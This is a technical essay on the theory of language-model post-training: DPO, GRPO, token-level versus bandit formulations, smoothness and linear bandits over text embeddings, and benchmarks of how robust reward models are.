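We can compute the left side from a trained model, and the right side is how much the token improved the response's prospects. In the drug example, this improvement is +0.07 for "is", +0.28 for "safe" and −0.72 for "dangerous". Adding these values up along a response gives its reward minus V(x), and V(x) cancels in comparisons as Z(x) did. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO learns a Q-function, which gives the expected total future reward after each possible action. The network's raw scores for the next token serve as the Q-function's values.

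They also allow rewards on individual tokens and prove that DPO can represent any such reward, up to changes that don't affect preferences between complete responses. For example, a penalty for a false answer could be assigned to the word "dangerous" or to the end token. Raters who compare whole answers would make the same choices either way, so we can't tell from their choices which word they objected to. DPO can only recover how each token changes the expected total reward.

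Only experiments can show whether a trained model recovers even this. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, then inserted two errors into a summary about a job offer and examined the token scores. The scores for the wrong salary and the wrong job level stood out, with little change elsewhere. The result is encouraging, but it is qualitative and comes from a few examples.

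The researchers also searched for high-probability responses instead of sampling one token at a time. Keeping the five best partial responses at each step raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. This fits their view that the search optimizes a learned, imperfect reward.

Rafailov and colleagues also explain why DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones, which practitioners had already noticed. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's own outputs is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative once the models differ. If the reference model has learned to imitate the preferred responses, their log-probabilities must fall on average. This explanation doesn't require treating each token as a separate decision, because the identity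 also holds when each response is a single arm.

### Do token-wise rewards favour the MDP?

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) argues that the token-level MDP is better than the bandit formulation, and offers a proof that it needs far fewer samples. It defines the reward of a response as the log-probability that a strong model gives it. The bandit learner receives only this total, while the token-level learner receives the log-probability of every token.

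With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of length H, the learner that sees only totals must try all A^H responses. According to Zhong and colleagues, the other learner needs about A/p trials, where p is the strong model's probability for its best response. With 50,000 tokens, 20 positions and p = 0.01, that is 5 million trials instead of 10^94. The count should probably include a further factor of up to H, since the learner may have to find the right token at each position in turn, but that would raise it to at most 100 million. This learner needs fewer trials because log-probabilities are never positive, so the running total can never rise. Once a prefix has become too unlikely, the learner can discard every response that begins with it.

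But the second learner receives H numbers per response and the first receives one. A bandit learner given the same H numbers could discard the same responses. The proof therefore shows that more detailed feedback helps, not that the MDP is a better description when feedback is a single score.

In practice nobody supplies those numbers. Zhong and colleagues propose reinforced token optimization (RTO), which first trains a model with DPO on ordinary comparisons of responses. It then uses that model's token scores as rewards for PPO, adding a reward model's score at the end of the response. They trained Llama-3-8B in several ways, including versions that moved the token rewards elsewhere in the response. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

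| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward at the end | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO, all rewards moved to the end | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RTO, rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO, rewards on every token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, total adjusted to equal the reward model's score | 27.52 | 19.2 |

The three middle rows are the most informative because each response has the same total reward in all of them, so the derivation above gives them the same optimum. Performance still improves as the rewards move closer to the tokens that earned them. The gain comes from easier credit assignment, which the token scores provide without further human judgments. The last row supports this explanation because its token scores no longer affect the total reward. Comparing that row with plain PPO is harder to interpret because PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model,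 while the RTO runs used a 1-billion-parameter one.

### GRPO and the claim of "RL in name only"

Much of today's training assigns no separate credit to tokens. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic dominate current practice. A prominent one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives each one an advantage:

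A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. GRPO multiplies this advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when the response was sampled, then averages over the tokens. Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio beyond a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, and the objective includes the usual KL penalty.

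Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that this set-up is really a contextual bandit and that GRPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples. Their derivation drops the KL penalty, citing work that found it had little effect, and assumes that all ratios stay within the clipping range. Since the advantage is the same for every token, it then comes out of the sum over tokens. For a response of length |y_i|, what remains is

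(A_i/|y_i|) · sum over t of the probability ratio for token t

At the start of an update all the ratios are 1, so the gradient for response i is A_i/|y_i| times the gradient of its log-probability. Correct responses become more likely and incorrect ones less likely, as in fine-tuning with positive and negative weights.

Samineni and colleagues tested this by comparing GRPO with fine-tuning that gives correct and incorrect samples equal weight. They used GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. These are the accuracies, in percent, for two Qwen-2.5 models.

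| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Fine-tuning, correct and incorrect samples | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |
| Fine-tuning, correct samples only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Fine-tuning, incorrect samples only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |

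The methods nearly tie on GSM8K, but this is weak evidence that they are equivalent, because training on incorrect samples alone does about as well. On Countdown, which separates the methods better, fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect samples matches GRPO on the smaller model but falls 5.5 points short on the larger one. Part of the difference may come from how the samples are weighted. GRPO's weights depend on how often the model succeeds, and equal weights match them only when half the samples in a group are correct.

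Samineni and colleagues are right that GRPO treats a response as a single arm, but their explanation conflates the MDP with the algorithm. The token-level MDP doesn't require every token to get equal credit. PPO uses the same states, tokens and final reward, but its critic assigns different credit to different tokens. This brought no benefit on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B reached 91.8% with PPO, 92.1% with GRPO and 91.5% with fine-tuning. The RTO results suggest that finer credit can matter more in open-ended chat.

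GRPO is still reinforcement learning, even though it resembles fine-tuning. The policy gradient for a bandit is already a weighted sum of log-probability gradients. It differs from ordinary fine-tuning in that the samples come from the model being trained and an external score determines their weights. Samineni and colleagues themselves attribute the method's value to this sampling and filtering.

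GRPO departs from the bandit objective by dividing by response length, |y_i|. This spreads a wrong answer's −0.58 over all its tokens, so each token of a 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token answer. On Countdown, the average length of incorrect responses eventually rose substantially under GRPO. Samineni and colleagues attribute this to even credit combined with division by length, but the gradient of the response-level objective has only the even credit. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division.

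### One probability ratio or many

The choice between responses and tokens also matters when the samples come from a model slightly different from the one being trained. This happens routinely because the model changes while older samples are still in use. Han and Hu add that training systems often generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign different probabilities even with the same parameters.

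The correction weights each sample by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. For a whole response, this ratio is the product of the token ratios. The response-level correction is unbiased but can be extremely noisy. If each token of a 1,000-token response is 1% more likely under the current model, the product is about 21,000, and a few such responses can dominate a batch. Token-level methods are more stable because they weight each token by its own ratio. Han and Hu show that these methods estimate the gradient of a different objective, since the prefixes still occur as often as they did under the old model. They are therefore reliable only when the two models are close.

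Clipping creates a further difference. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO lacks PPO's guarantee that each update improves the policy. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward at every token, but the right baseline is lower after "It isn't" than at the start. This discrepancy averages out only without clipping.

If the complete response is one action, the only baseline is the one at the start, and the problem disappears. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), from 2025, treats the response this way and uses one ratio for all of it. Hu and colleagues prove that GSPO converges for single responses, but only without its usual division by the group's standard deviation. PPO's guarantee assumes a perfect critic.

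### Replacing the prefix with a compact state

In the token-level MDP, two different prefixes are always different states, even if the difference between them is unimportant. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) proposes replacing the history with a summary that keeps only what matters for later choices, such as the current board in a puzzle. A learner that reaches a position by one route can then use what it learns there whenever it reaches the same position by another route.

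They trained Qwen3-4B on three puzzles, rewarding it only for a complete solution. One version was given the starting board and its moves so far, another was given only the current board, and a third was given all the boards and moves so far. These are the three versions' average success rates, in percent.

| Input to the model | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves so far | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
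| All boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

Showing the model the board accounts for most of the improvement on the two harder puzzles, and removing the history accounts for the rest. But Yuan and Xie required the models to output each move without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, the base model often worked out future boards. The experiment therefore shows that tracking the state is important, but it doesn't show how much an external state would help a model that can write out its reasoning.

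Their theory has a similar tradeoff. With histories, the error bound depends on how well the learner's policy covers the best policy's sequences of actions, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With compact states, the bound depends on coverage of states instead, but it has an added term, 2H³ε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the chance that a learned model of the puzzle predicts the next state wrongly. For 20 steps this term is 16,000ε, so it stays below 1 only if the model makes fewer than one error in 16,000 predictions.

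Yuan and Xie suggest that the state could be the current code in debugging and the lemmas proved so far in mathematics. Such a state is harder to find for an essay. A rater may care about tone, repetition or an early promise that the ending must keep, and a summary that omits any of these does not determine the value of what comes next.

### When something else writes part of the text

An assistant that uses tools alternates between its own output and replies from its environment, such as search results or error messages. Hu and colleagues point out that these replies make transitions nondeterministic. The model chooses its query but not the result, so it can't choose the whole transcript as a single arm.

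The KL penalty still splits into a sum, because the probabilities of the environment's replies are the same under both models and cancel. However, the formula for the optimum fails. Suppose an assistant can answer from memory for a guaranteed reward of 0.6, or search, which earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The reference model chooses each option with probability 0.5, and β is 0.1. Searching has the lower expected reward, 0.5, and the true optimal policy searches 27% of the time. If we treat each transcript as an arm, the formula raises the probability of transcripts with a successful search, even though the model can't control whether a search succeeds, and gives searching a total probability of 96%.

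DPO on whole transcripts has the same weakness. Zhong and colleagues' derivation contains an extra term for the gap between the expected and actual value of the next state. This term is zero when transitions are deterministic, but in the search example it is either +0.5 or −0.5, depending on chance. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on full transcripts could teach web-browsing agents to explore well, but their derivation assumes deterministic transitions, so it doesn't establish this.

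One alternative is to treat each turn as a decision. In their method, SeeUPO, Hu and colleagues assign each turn to a separate imaginary agent, and all the agents share the final reward. The method updates the last turn first and works backwards, so it optimizes each turn against improved versions of the turns after it. They prove that this converges to the best policy. In practice, the agents all share a single network, so an update for an early turn can also change the later turns that the method has just optimized.

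They tested it on two benchmarks in which agents operate apps and call functions over several steps. These are the average success rates, in percent, for two 14-billion-parameter models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.16 | 30.22 |
| PPO | 42.77 | 39.42 |
| GRPO | 40.89 | 42.43 |
| GSPO | 37.44 | 39.32 |
| SeeUPO | 53.07 | 60.80 |

Despite its guarantee for single responses, GSPO did worse than GRPO on average for both models, and both methods collapsed during training in one of the four settings.

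*COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) goes further and trains each turn as an independent contextual bandit problem. The task is to write a program over several attempts, with a failed test as feedback after each one. COBALT collects transcripts once from a reference model and cuts them off after each turn. It then trains the model to write the next program for the highest immediate score, so the model never generates a whole transcript during training.

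Ignoring later turns is reasonable if a bad attempt does little lasting harm. Chen and colleagues call this one-step recoverability: whatever the model wrote before, it can still write the best program next. They also prove that the loss from using the reference model's transcripts is at most of order T√η, where T is the number of turns and η is the largest KL divergence between the trained and reference models' distributions over the next program. But programs and the reasoning before them are long, and over 6,000 tokens, even an average divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 6. With three turns, T√η is then about 7, while the objective can't exceed 1, so the bound would be uninformative.

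The results are better than this suggests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the method raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 32.3% to 38.5%. At a comparable turn it scored 34.9%, against 30.5% and 33.1% for two methods that train on whole interactions. The training data differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* says in its ICML 2026 abstract that the method outperforms the other two, and in the later version that it matches them.

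The gains also depended on how often the reference model could recover. Where 25 to 50% of its transcripts contained a correct program, training raised the success rate from 30.1% to 57.4%. Where fewer than 25% did, the rate rose only from 2.1% to 7.9%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that misleading feedback or a basic misunderstanding of the problem can leave a model unable to recover in one step. A failed program can be rewritten, but in other tasks the damage may be permanent. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't restore it on its next turn, and training on immediate reward alone gives the agent no incentive to avoid deleting it.

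## Smoothness: whether similar texts have similar value

A learner that can't try every response could still do well if each trial also gave it information about similar responses. Bandit theory makes this possible by assuming that reward changes gradually with the distance between responses.

### How one trial informs others

Let D(y, y′) be a distance between two responses to the same prompt, scaled so that no two are more than 1 apart, and let μ(y) be a response's mean reward. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) requires every pair to satisfy the Lipschitz condition:

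|μ(y) − μ(y′)| ≤ D(y, y′)

Suppose a learner knows that one response has a mean reward of 0.3 and another has 0.6. Every response within a distance of 0.1 of the first has a mean of at most 0.4, so the learner can discard them all without trying them.

The simplest algorithm divides the space of responses into cells of width ε, picks one response from each cell and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on those. In d dimensions there are about K = (1/ε)^d cells. The learner loses up to about ε per round because the response it picked from the best cell may not be the best one there. It also loses about √(KT) in total while finding out which cell is best. Narrower cells reduce the first loss and increase the second. The two balance when ε = T^(−1/(d+2)), and the regret is then of order

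T^((d+1)/(d+2))

After T rounds in d dimensions, regret per round is T^(−1/(d+2)), ignoring constants, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 10^(d+2) rounds. That is 1,000 rounds in one dimension, 10^12 in ten, and 10^770 in 768, a common size for text embeddings. As with unrelated arms, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because the reward could be flat except for a small bump in one cell.

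Dividing a 768-dimensional unit cube into cells of width 0.1 gives 10^768 cells. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are fewer possible responses of up to 163 tokens than there are cells. For responses that short, the smoothness bound is worse than the one that treats every response as a separate arm.

These figures assume that texts fill the whole embedding space. Slivkins explains that the bound depends on covering numbers, which count the cells needed to cover the arms. If all responses to a prompt lay near a ten-dimensional surface, 10^12 rounds would be enough. At a billion ratings a day, collecting that many for a single prompt would still take almost three years.

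Regret can also be lower if good responses occupy a small part of the space. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) analyses an algorithm that uses narrower cells in promising regions. Its regret bound has the same form, with the zooming dimension in place of d. This dimension describes how fast the number of cells needed to cover the near-optimal arms grows as the cells get narrower. *Lipschitz Bandits with Batched Feedback* (2021) gives the example of arms on a line from 0 to 1, where each arm's mean reward equals its position. The arms within r of the best reward form an interval of length r. However small r is, the same number of cells with width proportional to r can cover this interval. The zooming dimension is therefore 0, and regret grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

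The zooming dimension can be 0 in 768 dimensions too, for example if reward falls in proportion to distance from a single best response. But the "fixed number" of cells is then at least 16^768, or about 10^925, because the 2008 definition covers a ball of radius r with sets of diameter r/8. Zooming therefore helps only if the good responses differ from one another in just a few directions.

### The kernel version

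Kernel methods express the same idea through similarity instead of distance. A kernel k(y, y′) is 1 for identical responses and near 0 for unrelated ones. A Gaussian process treats the unknown rewards as jointly normal random variables, with the kernel as the correlation between any two of them.

Suppose each reward has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and ratings have a noise variance of 0.25. The learner tries one response and gets a rating of 1. For a response with similarity 0.9 to that one, the expected reward rises to 0.9/1.25 = 0.72 and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.59. For a response with similarity 0.1, the expected reward rises only to 0.08 and the standard deviation hardly changes. The learner next tries the response with the highest expected reward plus some multiple of its standard deviation, so it favours responses that look good or that it knows little about.

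Guarantees for this method usually assume that the reward function has a norm of at most B in the space of functions that the kernel generates. This implies a smoothness condition:

|μ(y) − μ(y′)| ≤ B · √(2 − 2k(y, y′))

If two responses have similarity 0.99, their rewards can differ by at most 0.14B. If one is right and earns 1 while the other is wrong and earns 0, B must be at least 7. A larger B weakens the guarantee.

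### Which distance?

Both conditions depend on how we measure distance or similarity between texts. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Alternatively, an embedding model maps each text to a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. These cases are difficult for one or both measures:

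| Text | Changed text | Size of edit | Effect on value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe. | The drug is not safe. | One word | True becomes false |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 17 + 25 = 43 | One digit | Right becomes wrong |
| if n > 0 | if n < 0 | One character | A working program fails |
| The drug is safe. | Patients can take this medicine without danger. | Nearly every word | None |

With edit distance, the first three rows violate the Lipschitz condition, because some nearby texts differ sharply in value. We can restore the condition by allowing differences of up to L · D(y, y′), with a larger constant L. But the cells must then be L times narrower, which multiplies the number of trials by L^d. Suppose adding "not" moves a text a distance of 0.05 and changes its reward from 1 to 0. Then L must be at least 20, and the number of trials in ten dimensions rises from 10^12 to about 10^25.

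The paraphrase in the last row has the opposite problem, since two distant texts have equal value. This satisfies the condition, which limits only how much nearby texts can differ in value, so the guarantee still holds. But the learner wastes trials because it has to find the value of each paraphrase separately.

### Negation and numbers in embeddings

A good embedding places paraphrases close together and contradictions far apart. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested this with the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", which human annotators had given a similarity of 0.96 to a paraphrase about a polar bear study. In eight of nine embedding models, the sentence was closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and in the ninth the two were equally close. One model gave a cosine similarity of 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase.

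The full results are less one-sided. When people rated two sentences between 0.8 and 1 for similarity, the first sentence was closer to the second than to its own negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer 52% of the time. *Sentence Smith* (2025) reports that reversing a sentence's polarity misled embedding models 29% of the time, although one model did well on every type of edit. Cao also improved the models' handling of negation without retraining them, by giving more weight to the dimensions that respond to it. The embeddings therefore contain information about negation, but ordinary cosine similarity gives it little weight.

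Embedding models have more trouble distinguishing texts that differ only in a number. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 models on 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question has two answers that differ only in a number, and a model passes if its embedding of the question is closer to that of the correct answer. Average accuracy was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was highest, at 62%, for numbers such as 0.8, and at chance for four-digit integers.

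Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on lengths, weights, volumes and times. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the strings look alike. On average, the models were right 68% of the time about which of two quantities was closer to a third. Newer and larger models weren't clearly better. Training a linear model to reweight the embedding dimensions raised accuracy on new examples only from 66.9% to 68.4%.

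Embeddings with better numeracy would make some rewards smoother but not others. If a user asks for a rough travel time, 42 minutes is almost as good an answer as 43, so an embedding that places the two close together is helpful. But if the user asks for 17 + 25, the same embedding places a wrong answer, 43, next to the correct one, 42. No single distance suits both questions, because the size of an error matters only in the first.

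### Jumps in quality and errors in reward models

The feedback in alignment training often comes from a reward model, so we need to distinguish a response's score from its true quality. Two similar responses can get similar scores even though one is much better, or very different scores even though they are equally good.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows the first kind of error. One correct response describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes it wrong, but a reward model scored the two versions 4.48 and 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

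For the chat part of the benchmark, a language model inserted factual errors into good responses, and human annotators checked that the original was correct and the altered version was not. For code and math, the researchers sampled a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model and verified them with unit tests or known answers. The two solutions can differ in more than a word or two. Every response also comes in concise, detailed, and formatted detailed versions.

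One of the best reward models at the time, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the correct response 70.1% of the time on average. When the incorrect response was the more detailed or more heavily formatted one, its accuracy was 46.6%, below chance. Newer reward models may do better, but *RightDiff* (2026) still uses the benchmark because an older one, RewardBench, rarely reveals whether a model misses subtle errors or prefers a polished style.

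The annotators in *RM-Bench* were looking for factual errors, so their checks show that correctness can change sharply between similar texts. They don't show that ordinary raters' preferences change as sharply, because a rater in a hurry might not notice a wrong word. The preferences in a training set could therefore vary more smoothly than correctness does.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested for the opposite error. They started with RewardBench, in which each prompt has a better and a worse response, and applied 28 transformations that should not change which response is better. Some add harmless text such as quotation marks, some imitate everyday variation such as paraphrases and typos, and others are specific to code, math or safety. They tested ten leading reward models. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two of these models before and after some of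 the transformations.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward, 8B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 93 → 92 |
| One word deleted | 91 → 89 | 92 → 90 |
| Code with shortened names and no spare spaces | 93 → 91 | 99 → 96 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 |
| Answer formats swapped in math | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 90 → 59 | 92 → 59 |
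| Good code marked "bad", bad code marked "good" | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 |

Many harmless changes have little effect on accuracy, including rewriting code, which changes much of the text. The misleading comments in the last row are adversarial. The paraphrases are more relevant to ordinary use, but a language model wrote them and the researchers checked only a few by hand, so changes in meaning may explain part of that drop. However, accuracy measures only which response ranks higher, and Wu and colleagues found that the scores often changed a great deal even when the ranking didn't.

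They then trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for a response and for a paraphrase. The average accuracy loss across all transformations on ordinary chat fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but so did accuracy on the original pairs, from 93.6% to 90.5%. When they used the new model to pick the best of 64 responses, another language model usually preferred its choices to those of a conventional reward model. Training can therefore make scores more consistent across paraphrases, but this penalty doesn't train the model to detect a wrong word.

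If the learner's feedback is the reward model's score, the smoothness condition and any regret bound apply to that score. A reward model that misses small errors may satisfy the condition easily. The learner would then be guaranteed to find responses with high scores, but some of them would be wrong.

### Learning a representation in which reward is smooth

One reply to these failures is that we should look for smoothness in representations other than general-purpose embeddings. A suitable representation always exists, because we can map each response to its true mean reward, and the reward is perfectly smooth in that one dimension. But computing this map requires knowing the reward of every response, which is what the learner is trying to find out, so a useful representation has to come from less information.

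Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding by Elicitation*, give a bound for an imperfect representation. They assume that there is an ideal embedding in which the reward function has norm at most B, and that L limits how fast the kernel's features change with distance. If the learner's embedding is never more than η from the ideal one, and the learner finds a text within δ of the best according to its own approximation of the reward, then the text's true shortfall is at most

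δ + 2BLη

With B = L = 1 and η = 0.05, the imperfect embedding adds at most 0.1 to the shortfall. If B has to be large to allow for a jump in value when "not" appears, η must be correspondingly small to keep the added shortfall from growing. The bound shows what a good representation needs to achieve, but we can't compute it in practice because nobody knows the ideal embedding, which we would need to measure η.

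Narrow tasks provide better evidence that learned representations can help. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) trained a language model's embeddings together with a Gaussian process on 19 chemical optimization problems. Joint training worked better than using fixed language-model embeddings or features designed by specialists. *TabEmbed* (2026) trained embeddings on tables, and their similarity scores followed conditions such as "revenue greater than 500" much more closely than a standard model's scores did.

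Task-specific training also helped in robotics. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked models to score videos of robots for progress on a task, varying only the wording of the instruction. When the wording switched between describing an action and describing its result, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 61% of the videos both a failing and a passing score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 16%, and a small reward model trained specifically on robot data did so for 9%. Here the prompt changed rather than the response, but the learner faces a similar problem because rewards change for reasons unrelated to quality.

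### Optimizing prompts with few trials

Bayesian optimization is a common way to use smoothness when the learner can run only a few trials. The learner fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, uses its predictions and uncertainty to choose the next trial, and updates the process with the result. Applying this to text raises two problems. With a few dozen results and thousands of embedding dimensions, the predictions are almost uninformative. And once the learner has chosen a promising point in the embedding space, it has to turn that point back into text.

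Lin and colleagues address both problems in a method for improving system prompts, the instructions that precede every conversation with a chatbot. A language model reads the prompts tried so far and their scores, and proposes a few features that might matter, such as how firmly a prompt controls the answer format. It then rates each prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature. The Gaussian process picks a target in this small space, and the language model writes a prompt to match it.

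The method was tested on ten tasks with 30 trials each. Each trial measured a smaller model's accuracy on 250 or 500 questions. The method was best, or statistically tied for best, on all ten tasks. On one logic task it reached 76.8%, compared with 71.9% for the next best method, but on grade-school math it only tied. The Gaussian process predicted scores better than guessing the average did, and results got worse when random points replaced its choices. Both findings suggest that scores varied smoothly enough with these features for the result of one trial to help predict the results of others.

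A system prompt's score is an average over many questions, which makes it smoother than the value of a single response. If changing a word in the prompt turns 5 of 250 answers from right to wrong, accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points. Changing a word in a single response can take its reward from 1 to 0.

Even these averages are smoother on some tasks than on others. *SAGE* (2026) measured how the correlation between prompts' scores falls with the cosine distance d between their embeddings, and modelled the correlation as e^(−d/a). The range, a, was 0.66 on one task and between 0.17 and 0.18 on two others. At a distance of 0.2, the model gives a correlation of about 0.74 on the first task and about 0.32 on the others. The study covered only 58 to 96 prompts per task, all among the best the search had found, so the pattern might differ for prompts in general.

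*DRO-InstructZero* (2025) describes another approach, which searches over continuous vectors that a language model converts into instructions. Its kernel combines the similarity of the vectors with the similarity of the resulting instructions, so two vectors that produce nearly the same instruction count as similar even if they are far apart.

### Bandits on text embeddings

In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) compared bandit algorithms that use text embeddings with bandits in which a language model makes or evaluates each choice. In one task, the learner reads a bank customer's message and assigns it one of 77 labels, such as a declined card payment. It then receives feedback only on whether the label was right. In two other tasks, it sorts questions into 6 or 50 categories. The embedding-based algorithms often matched or beat the language models with a fraction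 of the computation.

The most detailed results are for an algorithm that assumes rewards are linear in the embedding, a stronger condition than smoothness. With 2 to 16 dimensions, the algorithm learned quickly but stopped improving at a low accuracy. With up to 768 dimensions, it became more accurate but needed more trials. The Lipschitz bound would require 10^770 trials in 768 dimensions. The algorithm succeeded there because the linear form gave it far fewer quantities to estimate.

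The language models did better than a Gaussian process and a linear algorithm on a simulated film-recommendation task when the reward depended on the meaning of the text. When the reward came from features extracted from the text, the best language-model method had a total regret of 2.6, compared with 8.2 for the Gaussian process and 10.2 for the linear algorithm. When another language model acted as judge, the regret was 35.6 for the language model, 65.6 for the Gaussian process and 43.2 for the linear algorithm, though the gap between the language model and the linear algorithm is not much larger than the variation between runs. Berdica and colleagues suggest checking whether proximity in embedding space is enough to recover the reward, and using a language model if it isn't.

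In the labelling tasks, unlike in open-ended generation, the same 77 labels are available for every message, so each label gets many trials. The embedding represents the customer's message, and the learner only has to recognize which messages are about the same problem. It doesn't have to find a good text among all possible texts, or distinguish a correct response from the same response with one wrong word.

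Prompt optimization is closer to generation because each arm is a text. A company can use one system prompt in millions of conversations, so it can justify testing each candidate on hundreds of questions, whereas a chatbot's response to one user's question may get only one rating or none.

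## Linear rewards in a fixed embedding

The algorithm that learned to label bank messages assumed that reward is linear in the embedding, that is, a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. If reward is also linear for generated text, a learner can predict the value of responses it has never tried, however many there are.

### Linear realizability

Let φ(x, y) be an embedding that maps prompt x and response y to d numbers. The reward is linearly realizable in φ if some vector θ satisfies, for every prompt and response,

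r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y) = θ_1 φ_1(x, y) + … + θ_d φ_d(x, y)

The learner knows φ but not θ, and sees only noisy ratings. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) describes this setup as the classical linear bandit. Suppose φ had two coordinates, one for accuracy and one for brevity. Two weights would then determine the value of every response to every prompt. The weights are the same for all prompts, so a rating on one prompt also helps the learner estimate the value of responses to others. A learner that treats responses as unrelated arms has to learn from scratch for each prompt.

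A linear reward is also smooth, because the rewards of two responses can differ by at most the length of θ times the distance between their embeddings. The cases that are difficult for smoothness are therefore difficult here too. For example, if adding "not" changes the reward sharply but barely changes the embedding, θ must be long.

### How LinUCB works

LinUCB, the standard algorithm for this problem, repeats three steps. It first estimates θ by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction errors on past ratings plus λ times the squared length of the estimate. With φ_s and r_s for the embedding and rating in round s, the solution is

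θ_est = V⁻¹ · (sum of r_s φ_s), where V = λI + sum of φ_s φ_sᵀ

The matrix V records how much the learner has explored each direction of the embedding space. The algorithm then forms a confidence ellipsoid, the set of all θ with

(θ − θ_est)ᵀ V (θ − θ_est) ≤ b²

For a suitable b, the true θ lies in this set in every round with high probability. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the learner has tried often and wide in the others. Finally, the learner picks the response with the highest reward that any θ in the ellipsoid allows:

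θ_est · φ + b · √(φᵀ V⁻¹ φ)

Suppose λ and b are both 1, and the learner has tried a response with embedding (1, 0) three times and received an average rating of 0.8. Then V is 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second, and θ_est is (0.6, 0).

| Embedding | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.85 | 1.21 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

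The learner picks the middle response, which is partly like the one that did well and also explores the second direction.

While the true θ stays in the ellipsoid, the regret in any round is at most 2b times the uncertainty of the chosen response. Each choice makes V larger in the direction of that response, which lowers the uncertainty there. Since there are only d independent directions, the squared uncertainties add up to about d over T rounds, ignoring logarithms, and the uncertainties themselves add up to at most √(dT). The ellipsoid has to allow for errors in d coordinates, so b is about √d. Multiplying the two gives a regret of order

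d√T

The number of responses doesn't appear because the ellipsoid limits θ, and θ determines every reward. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues published this analysis in 2011, and *Efficient Kernel UCB for Contextual Bandits* (2022) extends it to kernels.

### How many ratings this takes

In language models with about 8 billion parameters, the embedding dimension d is often 4,096. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret per round is then 4,096/√T, which falls to 0.1 after 40,960², or about 1.7 billion, rounds. A service that collects a billion ratings a day would reach that number in two days. The smoothness bound in the same number of dimensions would require 10^4098 rounds.

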